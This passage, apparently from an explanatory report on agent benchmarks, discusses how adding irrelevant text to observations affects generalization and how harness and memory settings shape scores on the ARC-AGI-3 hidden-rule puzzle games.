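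A further experiment changed only the observations, leaving the goal, valid actions and rewards the same. In about half of the training episodes, the researchers added irrelevant text to the state, such as a remark that the wall is blue. For the agents in the table, this raised the combined score in other environments by 7% after training in ALFWorld, 33% after WebShop and 6% after Sokoban. The version without recorded episodes also improved. The paper reports gains of 33% to 43% for this version, but the gains are 20% to 30% when calculated from the success rates it lists.

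This is better evidence than the ranking, because the two sets of agents differ only in the added text. But it doesn't show that the extra length caused the improvement. The additions also varied from episode to episode, which may have taught the agents to ignore irrelevant details, as random recoloring does for images. Adding the same irrelevant sentence every time would separate the effect of length from that of variety. The benefit was limited, as eight of the nine scores in other environments were still below the starting point.

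### Games with hidden rules and goals

In most of the environments above, the agent is told what to do. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of hand-designed, turn-based puzzle games, the player gets no instructions, rules or goal. According to ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark, players have to work out each game's dynamics and goal, then use this knowledge on harder levels. The Decoder reports that people without prior knowledge or instructions solved all 135 environments. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, frontier models scored 0.26%.

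By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on a set of games that are not openly published, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This result used the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember, which lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, again with a provider's harness. The winner of the foundation's separate competition, whose entries had to be open source and run offline, scored 72.56%.

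The two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ by 37 points although the model's weights are the same. The lower score came from the run at maximum reasoning effort, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes, so more reasoning doesn't explain the higher one. Memory probably matters a great deal. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled when it kept its previous reasoning and condensed long histories. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

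A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures a model and its harness together. Under the classification by Wibowo and colleagues, changing the harness is a change in policy implementation. A comparison between models should use the same harness for all of them, but the score with a provider's own harness is more useful to someone who plans to use the model that way.

Which games the system played also matters. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with 100% on the public demonstration games, which anyone can study in advance. ARC Prize notes that one competition entrant found that results on public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. Keeping games secret prevents a model from memorizing their solutions, but the model may still have practiced on many similar puzzles.

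The score depends on efficiency as well as success, since it compares how many actions the agent and human players take. An agent can lose points because it misreads the screen, takes too long to discover what the actions do, misunderstands the goal, plans badly or forgets what it has learned. A score of 62.7% could come from failing some levels or from taking too many actions to finish them.

An experimenter could separate two of these causes by running each game in four versions, with the rules and the goal each either hidden or stated. Suppose an agent scores 60% when both are hidden, 63% when only the rules are stated, 90% when only the goal is stated and 93% when both are stated. Most of its shortfall would then come from failing to find the goal, and practice at working out unfamiliar controls would help little.
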